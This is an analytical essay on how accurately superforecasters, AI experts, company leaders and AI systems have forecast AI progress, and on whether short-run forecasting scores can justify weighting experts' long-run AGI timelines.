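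The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have a log score of −4.6 and the experts −2.4. If he doesn't, the scores will be −0.01 and −0.09. A forecaster who gives unlikely events a higher probability than others do can therefore score slightly worse on many questions but much better on one.

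### Short timelines against long ones

A survey by the website AI Digest allows a more direct comparison of people with different timelines. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through social media and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and another group. Nearly three-quarters of the forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040.

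Forecasters could also give 80% ranges. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
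| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. The people with longer timelines did slightly better, averaging +0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would still appear 39% of the time. Weighting forecasters by these scores would therefore have changed the combined forecast of human-level AI very little.

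The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion, though. Only one forecaster in ten expected human-level machines after 2040, so the group with "longer" timelines mostly gave dates in the 2030s. It included few people like the researcher whose median date for AGI is 2065. The comparison also covers a single year, and a different year might have favoured one group.

Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%, whereas most other studies found heavy overconfidence. However, only 35% to 40% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have thought more carefully than the rest. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome upwards after publishing its analysis, so the figure of 86% could be slightly out of date.

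Revenue was the largest miss among the seven. In their written reasoning, many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple from $4.7 billion, the starting figure supplied by the survey. That figure was out of date, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, well below actual revenue, which grew to about 4.8 times its starting level. The outdated figure therefore explains only a small part of the error, and the rest came from an assumption about growth that many forecasters shared.

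Timing also affected the results. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from before the announcement. The earlier forecasts were about 30 percentage points too low, and the later ones about 10 points too high. In a ranking that ignored the date of each answer, some of the advantage of knowing about o3 would have looked like skill.

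Peter Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th out of 421, and Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied AI timelines, came third. Their results suggest that some forecasting skill carries over to AI, but Epoch AI mentioned these two as examples and didn't compare all participants' earlier records with their scores.

### Checking ranges before the answers arrive

Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence before anyone knows the outcome. Carlini (2025), an AI researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each he requested a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%. Most gave much narrower ranges, which overlapped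 so little that at most half of them could contain the true answer, whatever it turned out to be.

Suppose 100 people each give a range for the percentage of entrants that the AI system will beat, and 90 of those ranges should contain the true answer. If 50 people say between 60% and 80% and the other 50 say between 90% and 99%, at most 50 ranges can be right, because the two sets don't overlap. The group must therefore be overconfident on this question, even though nobody can yet tell which members are.

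Carlini saw overconfidence on all the questions, so it is unlikely that a single question simply divided an otherwise well-calibrated group. Some readers said with 90% confidence that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Others predicted that AI would do worse than half of the entrants in a programming contest. Carlini thought those readers were probably already wrong, because existing models could do better.

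This check needs no calibration questions, so an organiser could run it on an AGI survey as soon as the survey closes. It can reveal overconfidence only when people disagree. If all 100 people had given the same narrow range, they would have passed the check, even if the range was wrong. The check also can't provide weights, because it doesn't show whose ranges were better.

### Early results from the monthly panel

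Most questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have not reached their deadlines, but several forecasts have already failed or nearly failed.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026, in METR's tests | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
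| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance (experts) | Solved in September 2026 |

The first result looks worse than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the LiveCodeBench Pro score to reach 33% only by the end of 2030, so the outcome came five years early. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the forecast, the four best models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, which added just two to that total. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems,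 so the median expert missed by three.

On the Millennium Prize question, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes their reasons. Many people with low forecasts noted that only one of the seven problems had been solved in the 25 years since the prize began. Starting from base rates like this is usually a sign of a good forecaster, and a test on general questions would reward the habit. In this case, the record of human mathematicians was a poor guide to what AI could do. People with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That problem was later solved, but by OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind.

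The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them thought there was at least an even chance of such a result by 2030, and another quarter thought the chance was 10% or less. Weights could have made a difference on a question like this, because some experts were much closer to the truth than others, but it is only one question.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also tends to overstate the share of errors that are underestimates. A record score can only go up, so a forecast of 14% is proved too low as soon as any model reaches 33%, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes.

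Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that their median date for AGI was slightly earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Over the previous nine months, their expectations of AI's effect on society had risen about twice as much as the experts'. An analyst who gave experts more weight because superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress were too slow would now get a slightly later AGI forecast.

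### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

In some comparisons, AI company leaders have forecast more accurately than superforecasters or AI experts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

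That rule favors the company leaders. An event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as they said it would, and a superforecaster who was wrong by the same factor would get little credit. The leaders also made public statements instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores or check their calibration. They know about unreleased models, which helps their accuracy, but they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. Their record can help an analyst interpret their next statement, but not calculate how much weight to give them in a survey.

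Todd also scored himself. As a member of the monthly panel, he had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most panellists did, but AI had reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on the length of software tasks, forecasting six hours when most people said about three. Three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the two that missed were much too slow. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

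Todd traces his errors partly to arithmetic. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it instead of adding a fixed number of points. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months will reach 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will predict only 10%. Todd was also unsure whether a burst of faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected these mistakes at the end of 2025. If so, a forecasting score based on his earlier predictions would have been a poor guide to his later ones.

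The largest error in Todd's comparison came from AI researchers. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey.

One aggressive forecast has come fairly close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI could automate its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace their own scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%.

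This percentage depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject first gave a typical pace of between 58% and 66%, while averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Its forecast for OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. The revenue gap was wider by September 2026, when the scenario's figure for the largest AI company was $38 billion a year, while Todd estimates that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

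### AI systems that forecast AI

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human forecasters, and the AI systems that rival them on general questions, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

An AI system's good general record therefore has the same weakness as a superforecaster's. Adding such a system to a panel would improve forecasts on many subjects but might not correct the panel's shared error about AI.

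Alexander adds that some experts deny there is anything unusual to explain. One surprise proves little, and critics who look back for failures tend to remember the dramatic events that happened and forget the ones that didn't. A fair test would need all the forecasts these systems made about AI, including the many low probabilities they gave to events that never occurred. However, the errors have been in the same direction in several years, which a few unlucky questions can't easily explain.

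### Forecasts that were too high

Other collections of forecasts suggest nearly the opposite. *2025 in AI predictions* checked public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated what AI would be able to do. Its author warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect impressive AI.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a similar record of prominent claims. By September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks and judged one correct, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI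 would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Five forecasts are far too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site chose them because they were attention-grabbing. Its results also depend on holding them to strict deadlines. Under Todd's more flexible rule, some could count as only slightly optimistic.

Ordinary forecasters were sometimes too optimistic as well. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, small groups answered the questions that AI Digest had asked. Fifteen people together forecast a FrontierMath score of 65.7%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Twelve people forecast 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, where the outcome was 80.9%. But eight people put the AI companies' revenue at $16.3 billion, about half the true figure.

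Another ten people answered the SWE-bench question in February 2025, on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). Their combined median was 94%, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be below 90.5%. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI, so an analyst can't correct their forecasts by moving them all upwards. That correction improved the revenue forecasts but would have made these benchmark forecasts worse.

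### Benchmarks and real work

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about tests and revenue. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by now. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it did.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He used a general index of benchmark scores to estimate the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success on METR's tests. By 1 September 2026 the estimate was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own staff's use of AI and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

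Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model on benchmarks with the models that the companies had measured. When Naam estimated the benchmark figure for those same models, the gap fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also discusses the objections that his index may be a poor guide to METR's results, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks staff set may have been impossible. These could narrow the gap further, but they would have to explain a very large difference to close it. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas real work often has neither.

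Naam's evidence matters for choosing calibration questions, but it doesn't change the scores of people who forecast METR's results, because METR's tests settle those forecasts. Asking only about benchmarks will tend to favour people who expect fast progress, and asking only about jobs and economic growth will tend to favour people who expect little to change. Both kinds of forecaster have been right about something since 2024, so the choice of questions could affect who gets the most weight as much as the experts' skill does.

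## Can short-run scores tell us whose long-run timelines to trust?

Short-run scores are weak evidence about whose long-run timelines to trust. An analyst who weights AGI dates by these scores assumes that people who did well on questions about next summer will also do well on a question about the 2040s, that skill at forecasting benchmarks or investment extends to AGI, and that this skill will persist through large changes in the world. Each assumption has some support, but little of it comes from forecasts of AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Even if all three assumptions hold, weighting can do little to correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

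### From months to decades

Few people have made forecasts decades ahead that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable".

One of the longest tests comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

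Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else. At 10 and 25 years, they easily beat a formula that was given the true frequency of the changes being forecast. Almost all of their advantage over the others came from discrimination. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so a test of calibration alone would hardly have separated them.

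On borders, specialists did no better than other people, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast per extra year as on the other subject. Tetlock and his colleagues conclude that accuracy falls faster on subjects where expertise gives no advantage even in the short run. If so, an advantage on near-term questions would be some reason to expect one on long-term questions, but a comparison of two subjects is only weak evidence for this.

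The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war before 2022. A single event could therefore have changed who looked like the better forecaster over 25 years, and the arrival of AGI is also a single event.

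That study compared specialists with other people, whereas weighting forecasters by performance depends on a link between each person's scores at different horizons. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, provides some evidence of such a link. It reports that economic forecasters who did well at one horizon tended to do well at others, especially when they gave full probability distributions. But the forecasts in most economic surveys extend only a few years ahead at most.

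Short-run scores might even penalise forecasters who concentrate on the long run. According to *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?*, analysts who forecast further ahead were less accurate about near-term earnings, though the difference was smaller for those with more experience. This doesn't show that their long-range forecasts were any better.

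Simple comparisons of accuracy at different time horizons can mislead. Dillon analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for amateur forecasters, in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. The distant forecasts probably scored better because the questions were different, and many were about events that were easy to rule out. niplav compared forecasts on the same question in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* and found that those made closer to the resolution date were more accurate.

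Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, and that this bias was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. A correction fitted to the more active forecasters would turn a 70% forecast into 64% if the answer was less than a year away, and into 49% if it was more than five years away. Dillon warns against relying on the exact corrections, which worked poorly for long-range forecasts. Forecasters at every level of experience made this error on questions more than a year ahead, so giving more weight to experienced forecasters would not have removed it.

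*The knowability of the future* (PNAS, 2026), a much larger study, gives a more favourable picture of crowds. Gilead and colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, and found that the probabilities were well calibrated overall, across horizons from hours to years. A Russian-language account of the study, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that the crowds were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract. Accuracy then improved mainly because people became better at telling which events would happen.

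This suggests that a crowd can stay calibrated over long horizons while losing much of its discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. A calibrated crowd could give AGI a reasonable chance of arriving in each decade with no idea which decade is right. Because the study scored crowds, it can't show whether the individuals who forecast best over short horizons also do so over long ones.

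Another analysis, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), found that market prices are less well calibrated when the answer is further away. It measured calibration with a slope, which is 1 when prices match the observed frequencies and higher when prices are too close to 50%. The slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour before the answer and 1.32 when the answer was more than a month away. An analyst can correct a price by raising its odds to the power of the slope. For example, a price of 70 cents means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.32 gives odds of 3.06, or a probability of about 75%.

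So the market correction would raise a distant 70% forecast to 75%, whereas Dillon's would lower it to 49%. The two analyses covered different questions, people and time horizons, but the contrast shows that applying a correction from one setting to an AGI survey would be risky.

### From one subject to another

Good overall calibration can hide opposite errors on different subjects. NEWSru.co.il reports that the crowds in the PNAS study overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, but underestimated the chances of events involving elections. Similarly, an individual whose forecasts are ten points too high on technology and ten points too low on elections could look unbiased on a test with equal numbers of each.

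Forecasters usually overestimate probabilities on technology questions, but superforecasters' largest errors about AI in 2022 were underestimates. An analyst who lowered their probabilities to correct for the usual bias would have made those forecasts worse.

Skill may not even carry over to a new kind of question about the same subject. Alexander describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first. Many AGI forecasts have this form, because the forecaster assumes that investment will continue or that governments won't restrict research.

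How closely short-run questions relate to the long-run one also depends on how the survey defines its target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the arrival of a technical capability from its deployment and from the resulting changes in society. Benchmark forecasts are closest to the arrival of a capability. If the target is the year when machines will do most paid work, forecasters also need to judge what employers, voters and regulators will do.

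Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that records on AI capabilities carry over poorly to those other subjects. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, AI agents and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. But he also expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than has occurred, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, forecast that China would bring its AI laboratories together by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

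Nardo's explanation is that people could forecast capabilities by extending trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is no comparable trend to extend for whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt chip supplies. This seems right as an account of how people forecast, though the evidence comes mostly from one forecaster and two scenarios. Nardo also didn't compare forecasters with one another, so the people who are best at forecasting capabilities could still be better than the rest at forecasting politics, even if everyone is worse at it.

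The usual reply is that weak evidence of skill is better than none. In the Good Judgment Project, past scores predicted accuracy, while degrees and self-rated expertise had almost no relation to it. Multiplying the correlations of about 0.45 between seasons and 0.39 between subjects gives about 0.18 for scores on a new subject at a later date. At that correlation, the better scorer in a random pair would have a 56% chance of doing better on the new questions, and the average member of the top tenth would finish around the 62nd percentile. This rough calculation leaves out the move from forecasting months ahead to forecasting decades ahead, which would probably reduce the correlation further.

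That advantage is small, but a survey reader who would otherwise listen to the most famous expert should use it. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and score predictions by well-known commentators, including Warren Buffett. Its rankings use the Wilson score, which favors people who have made enough predictions to show that their accuracy isn't luck. In one common version, a commentator with 80 correct predictions out of 100 scores 71%, while one with 9 out of 10 scores 60%.

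The score doesn't adjust for difficulty, however, so a commentator could do well by making many safe predictions. Tabarrok, who ranked first, warns that the AI sometimes counts remarks about current events as predictions. Such records are a better guide than fame, but they would have to be much better to beat weighting forecasters equally, which also ignores fame.

### When the world changes

*All Forecasters Are Not the Same* reports that some participants did relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If a test happens to cover a calm period, weighting forecasters by their scores will favor the first group.

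Suppose there is a 5% chance in any six months that something breaks the current trend in AI, such as a new method or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. One expert always extends the trend with narrow ranges, while another allows for a break. The chance of no break during a six-month test is 95%, so the first expert will usually score better. But over 20 years, the chance of at least one break is 87%, so the approach that usually scores better on the test is also the one more likely to fail before the long-run question is answered.

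Repeating the calibration questions over several years would help, because they would be more likely to cover a break in a trend. But a panel would still see only a few breaks, and experts who handled one well might have been lucky or might have known about that particular kind of break.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

A large shared error can make weights almost irrelevant, even if the analyst knows exactly how good each expert is. Suppose 20 experts forecast the date of AGI, and all rely on the same mistaken assumption, which shifts their dates in the same direction. This shared error has a standard deviation of 8 years. Each expert also makes an individual error, with a standard deviation of 4 years for the two best experts and 6 years for the other 18. The individual errors are independent of one another and of the shared error.

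Averaging the dates reduces only the individual errors, so the typical miss is:

√(shared error² + remaining individual error²)

With equal weights, the remaining individual error is only 1.3 years, so the typical miss is √(8² + 1.3²), or 8.11 years. The best weights give 10% to each of the two best experts and about 4.4% to each of the others, which reduces the typical miss by about two days, to 8.10 years. Using only the two best experts increases the typical miss to 8.49 years, because averaging two forecasts cancels less of the individual error.

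Weighting helps much more if the better experts also have a smaller shared error. In the last column below, the individual errors are the same, but the two best experts have only half the shared error, typically 4 years instead of 8.

| How the analyst combines the dates | Everyone fully shares the mistake | The two best make half the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.11 years | 7.71 years |
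| Half the weight on the two best | 8.15 years | 6.20 years |
| Only the two best | 8.49 years | 4.90 years |
| Best possible weights, none below zero | 8.10 years | 4.90 years |

In the second case, the analyst has to find the right two people. If the analyst uses the test and picks two of the other 18 instead, relying only on them gives a typical miss of 9.06 years. Giving them half the weight reduces the miss to 8.09 years, compared with 7.71 for equal weights. A partial weight is therefore a reasonable compromise when a test might be measuring the wrong skill.

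Calibration questions can identify experts who avoid a shared mistake only if that mistake also affects answers to those questions. Two well-known models of AI timelines, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, show how such questions could miss a mistake. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the models' assumptions with what later happened. Both were close on how much companies would spend on computing power and how quickly it would become cheaper. But they assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

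With computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithmic gains of 200% a year make effective computing power grow almost 11-fold a year, while gains of 30% make it grow less than fivefold. A level that takes ten years to reach at the faster rate would take about 15 at the slower one. Calibration questions about data centres and chip prices would have given both forecasters good scores without testing the assumption that mattered most. Scoring them on how close their answers were to other forecasters' would not have exposed it either, since they agreed with each other.

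### How slowly timelines test themselves

The target question does provide some evidence before it has an answer, because each year without AGI counts against people who expected it soon. But this evidence accumulates slowly. If a forecaster gives AGI the same chance f of arriving in each year that begins without it, the chance that it will arrive within T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use this formula for risks that build up over time, and note that people tend to underestimate how fast these risks grow. A forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year should give it a 14% chance of arriving within three years, and one who gives it 15% a year should give it 39%. Both think AGI probably won't arrive within three years, so neither will be very surprised if it doesn't.

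| Years without AGI | Chance of this, at 5% a year | Chance of this, at 15% a year | Evidence for the 5% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 86% | 61% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 20 | 36% | 4% | 9.2 to 1 |

After three years without AGI, an analyst who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should put 58% on the first and 42% on the second. The evidence would favour the first by ten to one only after 21 years without AGI. If AGI instead arrived in the fourth year, the evidence from all four years would favour the 15% forecaster by 2.1 to 1, which is not decisive either.

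Narrow forecasts can be tested sooner. The researcher with a median of 2031 could have a 95% quantile of 2040, while the one with a median of 2065 could have a 5% quantile of 2040. If there were no AGI by then, that would favour the second researcher by 19 to 1. In practice, the first researcher would probably have switched to a later date long before 2040. An organiser who wants this evidence has to keep the original forecasts and score them along with any later ones.

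### Partial remedies

Intermediate milestones can provide evidence sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging calibration, and recommends tournaments on these milestones. It also suggests signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

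A milestone can help us choose between people with different timelines only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose the researcher who expects AGI in 2031 gives an 80% chance that AI will complete such a software project by the end of 2028, and the one who expects it in 2065 gives 40%. If AI does complete one by then, the evidence favours the first researcher by 2 to 1; if not, it favours the second by 3 to 1. Either result is stronger evidence than three years of waiting in the earlier example.

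The second researcher might also accept that the milestone had been reached but still expect AGI in 2065 because of some other obstacle. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools agree in advance on "reputational bets" and keep scorecards that encourage people to honour them. For example, the researcher could say before 2028 that reaching the milestone would bring their AGI forecast forward to 2050. Saying so publicly would make the result harder to explain away, though people could still refuse to commit to any milestone that might embarrass them.

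Medium-run questions could test the link between short-run and long-run accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament includes forecasts from 2022 that will have answers in 2030, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks about many quantities at several dates. Researchers could see whether people who were accurate in the first few years were still accurate after eight years. With 169 people, they could detect a moderate correlation but probably not one as small as 0.1. *2025 in AI predictions* describes a cluster of people who expect very large effects from AI by 2030, so researchers will soon be able to check whether the boldest timelines were right.

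Some of these questions will become less useful before they resolve. AI has already nearly mastered FrontierMath, for example, so the panel's forecasts of scores in 2028 and 2031 will now mostly show who was too cautious in 2025. An organiser needs some medium-run questions about quantities with no upper limit, such as AI's electricity use or the number of people in a given occupation.

A different scoring rule can make better use of early forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) proposed rules based on time as well as accuracy, and compared them with existing rules on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. But the data came from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and forecasts about the 2040s can't be scored under any rule until the outcomes are known.

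Simulated worlds could provide many more outcomes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with one thing changed. The institute aims to study conditional and causal forecasts, but a similar experiment could test whether accuracy a few turns ahead predicts accuracy hundreds of turns ahead. But a game has fixed rules, so success in one would be weak evidence that a forecaster can cope with a world whose rules change.

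Organisers can also score the reasons behind a date. They could ask each expert to forecast its inputs, such as spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms, and to say how the date would change if one of those forecasts were wrong. Cotra and Davidson would have scored well on spending and chip prices but badly on algorithms, and readers could have corrected their timelines without rejecting the rest of their work. Arguments that don't reduce to numbers are harder to score, because judges may prefer the ones they already agree with. Organisers can check whether an expert's answers are consistent without waiting for outcomes. An expert who gives a steady 5% chance a year but only a 20% chance over ten years has made a mistake, because 5% a year implies about 40% over the decade.

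Survey organisers can publish results under both equal weights and performance weights. If equal weights give a median date of 2047 and performance weights give 2039, the earlier date depends on trusting the calibration questions. If both give 2047, the choice of weights matters little to the median, though the whole panel could still be wrong. Organisers should also compare the chances of early arrival, such as within five years, because these can differ greatly even when the medians match.
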